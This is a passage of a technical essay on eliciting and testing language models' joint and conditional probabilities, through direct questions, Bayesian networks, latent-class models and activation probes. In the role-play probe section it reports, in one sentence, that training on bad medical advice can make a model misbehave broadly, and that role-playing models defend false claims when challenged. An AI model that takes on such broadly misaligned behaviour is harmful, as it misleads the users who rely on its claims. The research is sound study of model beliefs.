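A researcher can ask the model for the free cell in the inflation table instead of inferring it. If the model has already given 0.7 for falling inflation (A) and 0.6 for a rate cut (B), one more answer completes the table. If it gives 0.45 for both happening, the remaining cells are 0.25 for A alone, 0.15 for B alone and 0.15 for neither, and P(B given A) is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. The researcher could also ask for P(B given A) and multiply it by 0.7 to get the probability of both.

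When a supposition is unlikely, it is safer to ask for the conditional probability than the joint. If the head of the central bank has a 0.01 chance of resigning, an error of only 0.002 in the joint probability produces an error of 0.2 in the conditional computed from it, whereas an error of 0.2 in the conditional produces an error of only 0.002 in the joint.

Conditional questions may be harder for models than joint ones. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), models estimated conditional probabilities from data in the prompt less accurately than joint probabilities, because they first had to work out the conditionals from the joint distribution. The results also depend on how the question is asked. In *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), models' stated judgements of conditional statements correlated only weakly with the probabilities they gave to the words of the consequence after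 reading the condition.

A model's answers for P(A), P(B) and P(B given A) are consistent with some joint distribution as long as the P(A and B) they imply falls within the Fréchet bounds, which are often wide. Also asking for P(B given not A) allows a much stricter test, because the law of total probability then determines what P(B) should be. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that inflation falls, and a probability of 0.8 that rates are cut if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. Its probability of a cut should then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, so a direct answer of 0.6 is inconsistent with its other answers.

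Some items in *Latent Coherence* applied this test to claims made up of several smaller claims. When the prompt stated every number, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were too high relative to its other answers, by an average equivalent to about 5 percentage points near a probability of 0.5. When the prompt described the evidence in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers were too low, by about 8 points on the same scale. Asking directly for the probability of a conjunction can therefore give a different result from computing it from conditional probabilities.

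### Why pairs don't determine triples

With three claims, even the answers for every single claim and every pair can leave the probability of all three wide open. Suppose each claim has probability 0.5 and each pair has a joint probability of 0.25. If t is the probability that all three are true, we can find the other atoms by subtraction:

| Atoms | Probability of each |
|---|---|
| All three true | t |
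| Exactly two true (three atoms) | 0.25 − t |
| Exactly one true (three atoms) | t |
| None true | 0.25 − t |

Every value of t from 0 to 0.25 is possible. Let A and B be the claims that the first and second of two fair coins land heads. If C is the claim that the coins show different faces, A, B and C are never all true, so t is 0. If C is the claim that they show the same face, all three are true whenever A and B are, so t is 0.25. Each pair has probability 0.25 in both cases, but P(C given A and B) is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so the six answers provide no information about that conditional probability.

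A seventh answer, for the triple conjunction, completes the table. A complete table for ten claims needs 1,023 answers, so a researcher has to choose which questions to ask.

### Choosing the next question

We can compare possible questions before asking any of them. For each question, linear programming gives the range of answers consistent with the probabilities already elicited. We then add each possible answer in turn and recalculate the bounds on the target. A cautious choice is the question whose worst-case answer leaves the narrowest bounds.

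In the earlier example where the model also gave rising house prices (C) a probability of 0.8, its three separate answers restrict the target, the probability that all three claims are true, to between 0.1 and 0.6.

| Next question | Possible answers | Width of the target's range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B and C | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A and C | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

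The best choice is to ask about A and B together. If the answer is 0.5, the target lies between 0.3 and 0.5, because C can be false in at most 0.2 of the cases. When all the claims are fairly likely, it therefore helps most to ask about the least likely ones together and leave out the most likely one. Asking about all three together would give a single number instead of a range, but the other questions are still useful for checking it.

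Some extra information doesn't help. In the survey of card debt and car loans, Wu and Xiao calculated how each debt was related to owning investments, but the bounds on having both debts stayed at 0 to 40.6 percent. The lower bound would have risen only if the two debts' shares had summed to more than 100 percent among either investors or non-investors. The upper bound would have fallen only if car loans had been more common than card debt in one of those groups.

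### Do separately elicited conditionals fit together?

A researcher can also ask for the conditional probabilities in the opposite direction. Suppose the model gives falling inflation a probability of 0.75 if there is a rate cut and 0.6 if there isn't. These answers conflict with the earlier conditionals of 0.8 and 0.4, whatever the marginals are.

The *odds ratio* shows why. The odds of a rate cut are 4 to 1 if inflation falls and 2 to 3 if it doesn't, so falling inflation multiplies the odds by 6. In any joint distribution, a rate cut must multiply the odds of falling inflation by the same factor, because both ratios equal

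P(both) × P(neither) / (P(A only) × P(B only))

But the model's answers in the other direction give odds of 3 to 1 and 3 to 2, a ratio of only 2. Statisticians call a set of conditional probabilities *compatible* if some joint distribution has all of them, and these four are not.

When conditionals are incompatible, the joint distribution we calculate depends on the order in which we multiply. We can start with P(A) = 0.7 and use the conditionals for B, or start with P(B) = 0.6 and use those for A:

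| | Starting with inflation | Starting with the rate cut |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| A only | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| B only | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their corresponding cells. It equals the least probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is (0.11 + 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.02)/2 = 0.13.

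From this distance, D, Wu and Xiao derive a minimum error. Call the two calculated distributions P and Q, and let H be any target distribution. In each cell, the difference between P and Q can't exceed the difference between P and H plus the difference between H and Q. Adding up the cells and halving gives

D ≤ (distance from P to H) + (distance from Q to H)

If both distances on the right were below D/2, their sum would be below D, which is impossible. So at least one of the two orders is D/2 or more away from the target, whatever the target is. In the example, D/2 is 0.065.

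A researcher can compare the two orders without any data about the world, whether the target is the true frequencies in a population or the model's own joint distribution, if it has one. The comparison doesn't show which order is closer to the target, and two orders that agree may share the same error. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that conditionals derived from activations also change when the two claims in a probed conjunction are swapped.

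### Wu and Xiao's survey experiments

Wu and Xiao applied the order check to Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities instead of text. They took their questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. In each request, they described the survey, listed any answers already known for a respondent, and asked how that person had answered another question. They then compared Jev's combinations of answers with the respondents' real ones.

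They tested two sets of three questions, each in two orders, with the second and third questions swapped. One set asked about investments, card debt and car loans. The other asked about racial discrimination, the state of race relations and how to improve them. They took the share of respondents giving each answer to the opening question from the survey. Jev then supplied probabilities for the second answer given the first, and for the third answer given the first two.

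The two orders differed by 8.8 percent of the probability for the debt questions and 11.9 percent for the race questions. At least one order must therefore be wrong by at least 4.4 percent for the debt questions and at least about 6 percent for the race questions. Random variation probably doesn't explain the gaps. Wu and Xiao sent each request three times, and the answers typically varied by about 2 percentage points. Whichever of the repeated answers they combined, the orders differed by at least 6.5 percent for the debt questions and 8.6 percent for the race questions.

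The actual errors on the race questions were much larger than the minimum, at 30.7 percent in one order and 24.2 percent in the other. When Wu and Xiao used the first answer to predict each of the last two separately, the error was 23.1 percent. That method gives the same result in either order because it never uses one of the last two answers to predict the other, so agreement between orders doesn't guarantee accuracy.

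For the debt questions, letting Jev use the card-debt answer when predicting car loans reduced the overall error from 15.3 to 13.5 percent. But Jev still put the share of people with both debts at 16.1 percent, compared with 28.0 percent in the survey. Part of the shortfall comes from a weak association between the two debts. The odds of having a car loan were 1.7 times as high for people with card debt as for people without it in Jev's distribution, and 3.3 times as high in the survey. Jev also put the separate shares too low, at 43.7 percent for card debt and 30.6 percent for car loans, when the true figures were 52.1 and 40.6 percent.

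We can separate the two errors by correcting one at a time. About 24 percent of people would have both debts if we used the true shares with Jev's odds ratio, compared with about 19 percent if we used Jev's shares with the true odds ratio. Most of the shortfall therefore came from Jev's shares, and better answers about the odds ratio alone would not have fixed it.

Better predictions did not guarantee accurate associations either. Telling Jev whether a respondent thought the economic system was unfair improved its predictions of whether they thought corporations made too much profit, but Jev overstated the association between the two opinions, with an odds ratio of 9.9 instead of 6.7. Predictions also improved for a pair of questions about the future of race relations and public education, but Jev understated the association, with an odds ratio of 2.6 instead of 7.5. For opinions on labour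 unions and the economic system, Jev's odds ratio of 2.7 was close to the true value of 2.8.

In one case, extra information made the predictions worse. Among men who said they had traditional values, Jev estimated that 16 percent would think men and women are good at similar things in the workplace. In the survey, 56 percent did. Telling Jev when the survey took place didn't solve the problem.

These comparisons measure how accurate Jev's answers are about a population, not whether they match Jev's beliefs. Jev might believe that card debt and car loans overlap less than they do, in which case 16.1 percent could be a faithful report of a mistaken belief. The disagreement between the two orders is better evidence about Jev itself, because it shows that no single joint distribution fits all of its answers. Wu and Xiao chose their questions by hand and tested only one version of Jev, so their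 results don't show how common such disagreements are.

### Bayesian networks

Another approach is to ask for only some of the conditionals and fill in the rest by assuming independence. A *Bayesian network* is a graph in which arrows run to each variable from its "parents". Using one means assuming that, once a variable's parents are known, it is independent of all other variables except its descendants. The joint distribution is then the product of each variable's probability given its parents. For ten yes/no claims with at most two parents each, 35 answers are enough, compared with 1,023 for a joint distribution without these assumptions.

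The earlier example, in which a recession explained both falling inflation and a rate cut, is a small Bayesian network. Arrows run from the recession to the other two claims. There is no arrow between those two because we assume they are independent once we know whether there is a recession.

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) had models estimate the probabilities in 80 published Bayesian networks on subjects from healthcare to finance. They gave the models each network's graph and asked questions such as how likely lung cancer is in a smoker. Most models did better when they gave the probability of each of a variable's possible values in a separate answer than when they gave them all together. The separate answers did not always sum to 1, so the researchers divided each by the total.

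Nafar and colleagues measured how far the resulting joint distributions were from the published ones. Distributions built from the stated probabilities of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were closer than distributions that treated all values as equally likely. Those built from token probabilities were further away than those built from random numbers. Combining GPT-4o's answers with three samples drawn from a network gave a better estimate than 30 samples alone. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the published networks may have been in their training data.

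The results of this method depend mostly on the graph, and the study didn't test whether the graph matched the connections in the models' beliefs. A network also yields a coherent joint distribution even when a model's conditionals are incompatible, because the researcher asks about each connection in only one direction and never sees the contradictory answers. To test a missing arrow, the researcher has to ask a question that the network makes redundant. In the recession example, if the graph is right, the model's probability of a rate cut in a recession should be the same whether or not inflation also falls.

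### ANCHOR

*ANCHOR* (2026), by Qiu, Luo and colleagues, describes a method that doesn't need a ready-made graph. A language model lists factors that might bear on a choice between two outcomes, and the method picks out those that apply to the case at hand. The model then estimates the probability of one outcome given each factor. The simplest version, called *naive Bayes*, assumes that the factors are independent once the outcome is known:

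P(outcome 1) = Π φ / (Π φ + Π (1 − φ))

Here φ is the probability of outcome 1 given one factor, and Π means multiplying over all the factors. Two factors that each give φ = 0.8 yield 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If both factors state the same fact in different words, the answer should still be 0.8. Qiu and colleagues therefore add a second version, in which the model groups related factors under a hidden common cause. Factors in the same group then need to be independent only once that cause is known. The final estimate is a weighted average of the two versions' estimates.

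The formula also assumes that the two outcomes are equally likely before we consider any factors. Bayes' rule requires the probability of each factor given the outcome, but the model supplies the probability of the outcome given the factor. In naive Bayes, this substitution doesn't change the result if the outcomes start out equally likely. Otherwise, the formula counts the starting probability again with every factor. Suppose outcome 1 starts with a probability of 0.8 and three factors are irrelevant. The correct φ for each factor is 0.8, but the formula combines them into a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.8.

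Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method's probabilities agreed with human judgements of which of two conditions better supports an outcome. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while asking the same model directly for probabilities scored 0.47. Removing the hidden causes lowered the method's score by 0.09 with this model but by 0.01 with a smaller one. On fact-checking and planning questions, the method also chose the correct outcome more often than most alternative methods did.

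Neither test compared the results with a known joint distribution. The human judgements concern only the order of the probabilities, so the method could get the order right while making every probability too extreme.

### Recovering the joint distribution from pairs or triples

A *latent-class model* assumes that each case belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that the claims are independent within each class. The researcher doesn't need to know what the classes are. Kargas, Sidiropoulos and Fu (2017), in *Tensors, Learning, and 'Kolmogorov Extension' for Finite-alphabet Random Vectors*, show that any joint distribution has this form if there are enough classes, so the model restricts the distribution only by limiting their number. If there are few enough classes, the joint probabilities of every three claims generally determine the whole distribution.

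Pairs are usually not enough, as we can see with two classes and yes/no claims. Let w be the share of cases in the first class, and let dⱼ be the difference between claim j's probabilities in the two classes. Then

P(j and k) − P(j) × P(k) = w(1 − w) × dⱼ × dₖ

A change in w can be offset by a change in the differences, which leaves every pair the same. For example, suppose ten claims have the same probability as one another within each class:

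| | Two equal classes | Classes of 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each claim in the first class | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability of each claim in the second class | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Any one claim | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any two claims | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Any three claims | 0.185 | 0.197 |
| All ten claims | 0.014 | 0.070 |

Both models fit every answer about single claims and pairs, but they differ on triples and larger sets. One assigns five times as much probability as the other to all ten claims being true.

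Kargas and colleagues confirmed the advantage of triples in simulations with five variables, each with ten possible values. Given exact probabilities, their method recovered the joint distribution almost perfectly from triples, but with errors of 15 to 19 percent from pairs. They also used the method to classify real data and predict film ratings.

*Recovering Joint Probability of Discrete Random Variables from Pairwise Marginals* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) proves that pairs can be enough under a stricter condition. Roughly, each class must have some answers that are very rare in the other classes. With two classes, such as "recession" and "no recession", some answers would have to be impossible in a recession and others impossible without one.

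In simulations, the method based on pairs did better than the one based on triples when data were scarce, because pairs are easier to estimate. But with a million samples and data that only loosely met the condition, the pair-based method had an error of 8 percent and the triple-based method had an error of 3 percent. The pair-based method also did well at classifying real data and predicting film ratings.

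Neither paper tested language models, whose answers may be too imprecise for this kind of recovery. In the ten-claim example, the two models' triple probabilities differ by 0.012, less than the typical variation in Jev's answers to a repeated question. A researcher would have a better chance of telling the two models apart by asking how likely it is that all ten claims are true.

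## Can probes of a model's activations recover joint and conditional beliefs?

The methods described so far depend on a model's answers, which vary with the wording of the question. A truth probe uses the model's activations instead, and a researcher can apply it to "inflation will fall and the central bank will cut its rate" as easily as to either claim alone. But it is hard to establish what the resulting number measures.

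### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, such as "Surat is in India". For each one, they take the activations from one layer, usually at the statement's last token. These form a list h of thousands of numbers. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

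p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and constant b until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0, and leaves the language model unchanged.

A probe might learn to recognise wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with a classifier given only the words. After training on comparisons of numbers, the classifier classified 49 percent of Spanish–English translations correctly, no better than guessing, while probes of two models classified 97 percent correctly. But when all the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the probes were right 7 percent of the time for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one. A score of 7 percent is far below chance, which points to a systematic error. The smaller model's probe had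 probably learned to detect that the first number was larger, which makes "smaller than" statements false.

Researchers often add a calibration step, which rescales a probe's outputs so that about 70 percent of the statements that score 0.7 are true. The score then estimates how likely a statement is to be true, which can differ from the model's own confidence. Suppose a model is overconfident, and only 70 percent of the claims it considers 90 percent likely are true. A calibrated probe should give those claims 0.7, even though the model's own probability for them is 0.9.

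### What a truth probe may be tracking

A probe could also respond to something other than belief, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing characters from the past and measured probe scores for false claims those characters would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that an "aether" carries light waves. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

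After training on 300 in-character answers for each character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time. But its probe scores for the character's false beliefs rose by only 0.05, and it defended 14 percent of those claims when challenged. A deeper form of character training, based on a written description of the character's outlook, raised the scores by 0.12 and the share defended to 62 percent. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave far more broadly, produced the largest change, raising scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

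Probe scores also helped predict which individual claims a role-playing model would defend. The model defended claims about 7 percent of the time when their scores were one standard deviation below average, and about 27 percent of the time when they were one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak, but it suggests that the probes measure something that affects behaviour.

Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may still be measuring coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Their figures allow for this, because the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after the first kind of training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above an average falsehood. The model might have been less certain that these claims were false, or the probe might have responded to how plausible they sounded.

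Putting statements into a chat format also shifted all the scores, so the researchers only compared scores with one another. That was enough for their purpose, but Fréchet bounds depend on the scores' absolute values.

### From single statements to compound ones

Suppose a probe gives 0.7 for falling inflation (A) and 0.6 for a rate cut (B). These are marginals, so the joint probability x can again be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. The activations contain far more information than the probe's two outputs, but the model processed the two sentences separately. To learn about x, a researcher must probe a sentence that contains both claims, or know how the model stores its joint beliefs.

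Probes trained on simple statements generalize to compound ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that these probes could classify both "and" and "or" statements in Llama 3.1 8B, though they did better on "and" for several topics. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) also found that they generalized, but in the same Llama model the best layer for compound statements was two layers deeper than for simple ones. In Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary probe gave unstable results.

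These tests used facts that a model may be almost certain about. If two claims have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, the Fréchet bounds put the probability of their conjunction between 0.95 and 0.97. A probe can therefore classify such conjunctions correctly without revealing how the model connects two uncertain claims.

In some experiments, researchers know what the model should be representing because they train a small network on sequences from a random process they designed. They can then calculate the *belief state*, the probabilities an ideal observer would give to the process's hidden states, and fit a linear regression from the activations to those probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) used a process with five independent parts. Representing their joint distribution would have taken 242 dimensions, while representing the parts separately would have taken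 only about 10. Eleven dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation in the activations, so the network had stored the parts separately. This lost no information, because the joint distribution of independent parts is the product of their separate distributions.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that influence each other. A linear probe recovered the belief states about both almost perfectly. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) found belief states in ordinary language models after they had read at least 15,000 tokens from such a process. For inflation and interest rates, however, nobody can calculate the correct belief state, so the regression has no target.

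### Contrast-consistent search

An influential early method replaced labels with a law of probability. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows even when people can't check the answer. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then trains a probe to minimise the average of

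[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two texts. The first term is zero when they sum to 1. The second penalises indecision, because otherwise a probe could minimise the loss by outputting 0.5 for every text. The loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.09 for 0.7 and 0.3, and 0 for 1 and 0. It therefore favours certainty even where a model is rightly uncertain.

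Across five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71 percent of the time on average, compared with 67 percent for the models' own answers after calibration and 84 percent for a probe trained with labels. When a prompt began with wrong answers, one model's accuracy fell from 80 to 71 percent, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent.

Burns and colleagues needed only to separate true answers from false ones, so they linked each claim to its own negation but not to other claims. Training on questions about inflation and interest rates would add two separate terms to the loss, and neither would constrain x. Conjunctions had a small role in their proposal. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", but in principle a conjunction of a true claim and a false one could, because it must be false.

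The method's main weakness is that many features besides truth satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes/no feature of a question satisfies it. For example, a probe could output 1 and 0 if the question contains the letter z, and 0 and 1 if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then always zero. The proof doesn't show that training finds such probes, so they also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

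The loss also doesn't determine the scale of the probabilities. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that only the size of the weights affects how confident such a linear probe is. If there is no constant term, doubling the weights turns 0.7 into 0.84 and 0.6 into 0.69. The outputs for each claim and its negation still sum to 1, but the range for x changes from 0.3–0.6 to 0.54–0.69.

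### Adding more probes and related claims

Hess and Levine propose extending the method to related claims, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". They would train one probe for each of several layers, using several wordings of each claim. Training would minimise the sum of an incoherence term and an indecision term.

The incoherence term is the distance from all the probes' outputs to the nearest coherent probabilities, measured in any of the ways used to repair incoherent reports. For a single claim and its negation, twice the squared error equals the first term of the original loss. With more claims, the new term detects contradictions that the original misses, such as the earlier probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.24 for A, B and "A and B". The original term misses this contradiction if each probability sums to 1 with that of its negation. The new term also grows when layers or wordings disagree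 about the same claim, so we cannot tell from a high value which problem caused it.

They suggest several measures of indecision. One is the highest entropy of any joint distribution that fits the repaired probabilities. This would be 1.85 bits if the only claims were A and B, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and zero if every claim had a probability of 0 or 1. Another option is to leave out the indecision term and measure incoherence with a KL divergence. Random noise in a probe's total w · h + b changes its output less when the output is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. With noise of standard deviation S, the expected incoherence is about S²p(1 − p)/2, which is 0.125S² when p is 0.5 and 0.045S² when p is 0.9. Noise alone would therefore push the probe towards decisive answers.

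Hess and Levine hypothesise that a model's beliefs arise from many internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict, and that each probe captures one of these rules. If the incoherence stays high after training, the model may have no beliefs about the claims, or it may have beliefs that the probes missed.

No later study appears to have tested this proposal. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) compared other losses a year earlier, but they also concerned pairs of a claim and its negation.

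The extra claims would rule out some features that a probe could mistake for the model's beliefs. A word added at random to "A", "B" and "A and B" would usually break the rules for "and". But Alice's opinions would give zero incoherence and zero indecision if they were logically consistent, and so would any other consistent way of calling each claim true or false. Rewarding decisiveness also works against recovering an uncertain joint belief, because indecision is lowest when all the probability is on one atom.

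### Probing "Given x, P"

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad probed conditional statements directly. They started from a philosophical theory that a stable belief stays probable when you suppose anything the believer doesn't reject. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

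The researchers tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, and some were about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. The researchers labelled this last group "Neither". For each statement, a calibrated probe gave probabilities for "True", "False" and "Neither". They counted a statement as a belief if the most probable label was "True", and as a suspended belief if it was "Neither".

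A second probe read statements of the form "Given x, P", where P was a belief and x was any other statement that the model did not disbelieve. (Here x is a statement, not a joint probability.) The researchers labeled the conditionals used to train this probe according to a theory by the logicians William Cooper and John Cantwell. If x is false, "Given x, P" is Neither; otherwise it has the same label as P.

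The probability of True for "Given x, P" serves as the estimate of the conditional belief. The stability of P is the share of statements x for which this estimate stays above the lowest probability of True among the model's beliefs in that subject. For the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The probability of P alone predicted less than half of the variation in stability.

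### The four inequalities

The three sets of probabilities, for P, for x and for "Given x, P", are coherent if one joint distribution over the nine combinations of labels reproduces them all. Dies and colleagues prove that such a distribution exists exactly when four inequalities hold. In each, the larger side minus the smaller side is the probability of one or more of the nine combinations, so it can't be negative.

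| Inequality | What the difference measures | Pairs that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| "Given x, P" true ≤ P true | x false and P true | 2–13% |
| "Given x, P" false ≤ P false | x false and P false | 45–94% |
| x false ≤ "Given x, P" neither | x not false and P neither | 3–32% |
| "Given x, P" neither ≤ P neither + x false | x false and P neither | 68–97% |

The ranges cover all 36 combinations of model and subject. In none of them were more than 0.21 percent of the pairs exactly coherent. An invented example shows how easily a pair can fail:

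| | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| x | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "Given x, P" | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The second inequality fails because 0.03 is more than 0.02, and the fourth fails because 0.09 is more than 0.02 + 0.02. Since P is a belief and x is not a disbelief, the limits on the right are usually small, so even a little probability on False or Neither can exceed them.

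The researchers therefore also measured the distance to the nearest coherent probabilities, as the root mean square of the nine changes. It is 0.014 in the example, and the study's median was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. These corrections are modest, but they are averages over nine numbers, and even a small correction could move a conditional across the threshold and change the stability score.

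The first inequality implies that supposing x can never raise the estimate for P in a coherent system, whereas an ordinary conditional probability can be higher than the marginal. Take A and B from the inflation example, and suppose they have a joint probability of 0.45. "Given A, B" is then true with probability 0.45, false with probability 0.25, and Neither with probability 0.30. The ordinary conditional probability is 0.45/0.70, or 0.64, so falling inflation raises the probability of a rate cut above its marginal of 0.60. But the study's measure would fall from 0.60 to 0.45, because it is a joint probability. The difference is small when x is almost certainly not false, and large when x is uncertain.

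### Why two estimates agree on ranking but not on size

Dies and colleagues chose this measure so that a shift from True to Neither would count against a belief. They also tried a second estimate that is closer to an ordinary conditional probability. A probe applied to "x and P" gave a probability for each of the nine combinations of labels. They then divided the probability that "Given x, P" is true by the probability that it is either true or false.

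Suppose "Given x, P" has probability 0.45 of being True, 0.05 of being False and 0.50 of being Neither. The first estimate is 0.45, and the second is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the belief is retained only under the second estimate. Both estimates rise when probability moves from False to True, so they tend to rank beliefs similarly. The median rank correlations between the two stability scores were 0.78 for cities, 0.81 for medicines and 0.71 for words. But dividing by a number below 1 raises the second estimate while the threshold stays the same, so most stability scores based on it were close to 1.

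### Do less stable beliefs change more under pressure?

To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." After each challenge, they measured how far the probability of the original answer had moved in either direction.

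On average, the less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were typically small, from 0.01 to 0.03. Only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero, one was entirely below it, and the other 24 included it. With the second estimate, the less stable beliefs moved more in 26 of the 36 combinations.

So a belief's stability probably carries some information about behaviour that its probability alone does not. This doesn't validate the conditional probabilities, because a doubtful user challenged the model without asking it to suppose any x.

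### Can these probes recover conditional beliefs?

Dies and colleagues accept that probes calibrated to truth labels do not necessarily measure the model's own confidence. They describe the probes' outputs as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a statement, and do not claim to observe a unique set of hidden probabilities. They prefer probes to direct questions because a model's answers may be poorly calibrated and change with the prompt.

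A more serious problem is that the labels for conditionals depend only on whether x and P are true, false or Neither, and not on any connection between them. A probe could get every training label right by judging x and P separately. If it treated them as independent, its probability of True for "Given x, P" would be

(probability that P is true) × (1 − probability that x is false)

If False and Neither were calculated in the same way, these outputs would satisfy all four inequalities exactly. So neither accurate classification nor perfect coherence would show that the probe had found a connection between two claims.

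The labels also depend on the choice of theory. In de Finetti's older theory, "Given x, P" is Neither whenever x is Neither, which would change the labels for two of the nine combinations. The researchers chose Cooper and Cantwell's version because it allows a suspended belief to serve as a supposition. They acknowledge that other theories would define different kinds of stability, and leave open which best predicts behaviour.

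Most of the suppositions also had nothing to do with the belief. A model's belief about Surat was tested against more than a thousand others, nearly all about different cities. An unrelated supposition should hardly change an ordinary conditional probability, so a drop may show only that extra text affects the activations. The researchers suggest that putting x before P could shift probability towards Neither. However, the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or unstable across different models, even after adjusting for probability. The researchers note that this agreement could come from the statements or the probing method as well as from the models' beliefs.

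The coherence test examines only one pair at a time, and every pair can be coherent even when no joint distribution fits them all, as with the three candidates for head of the central bank. Dies and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat coherence as a standard for measuring how far a model departs from probability theory, not as proof that it has one global distribution. They also consider the ranking of beliefs more reliable than the scores. That is a reasonable defence of their measure of stability, but a ranking isn't enough to calculate a joint or conditional probability.

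A better test would use pairs of statements whose connection is known. For example, France is in Europe, so the probability that the invented city of Norminsk is in Europe, given that it is in France, should be close to 1 even for a model that doesn't know where Norminsk is. Under the study's labels, both statements and the conditional are Neither, so a probe trained on those labels would learn to give the wrong answer.
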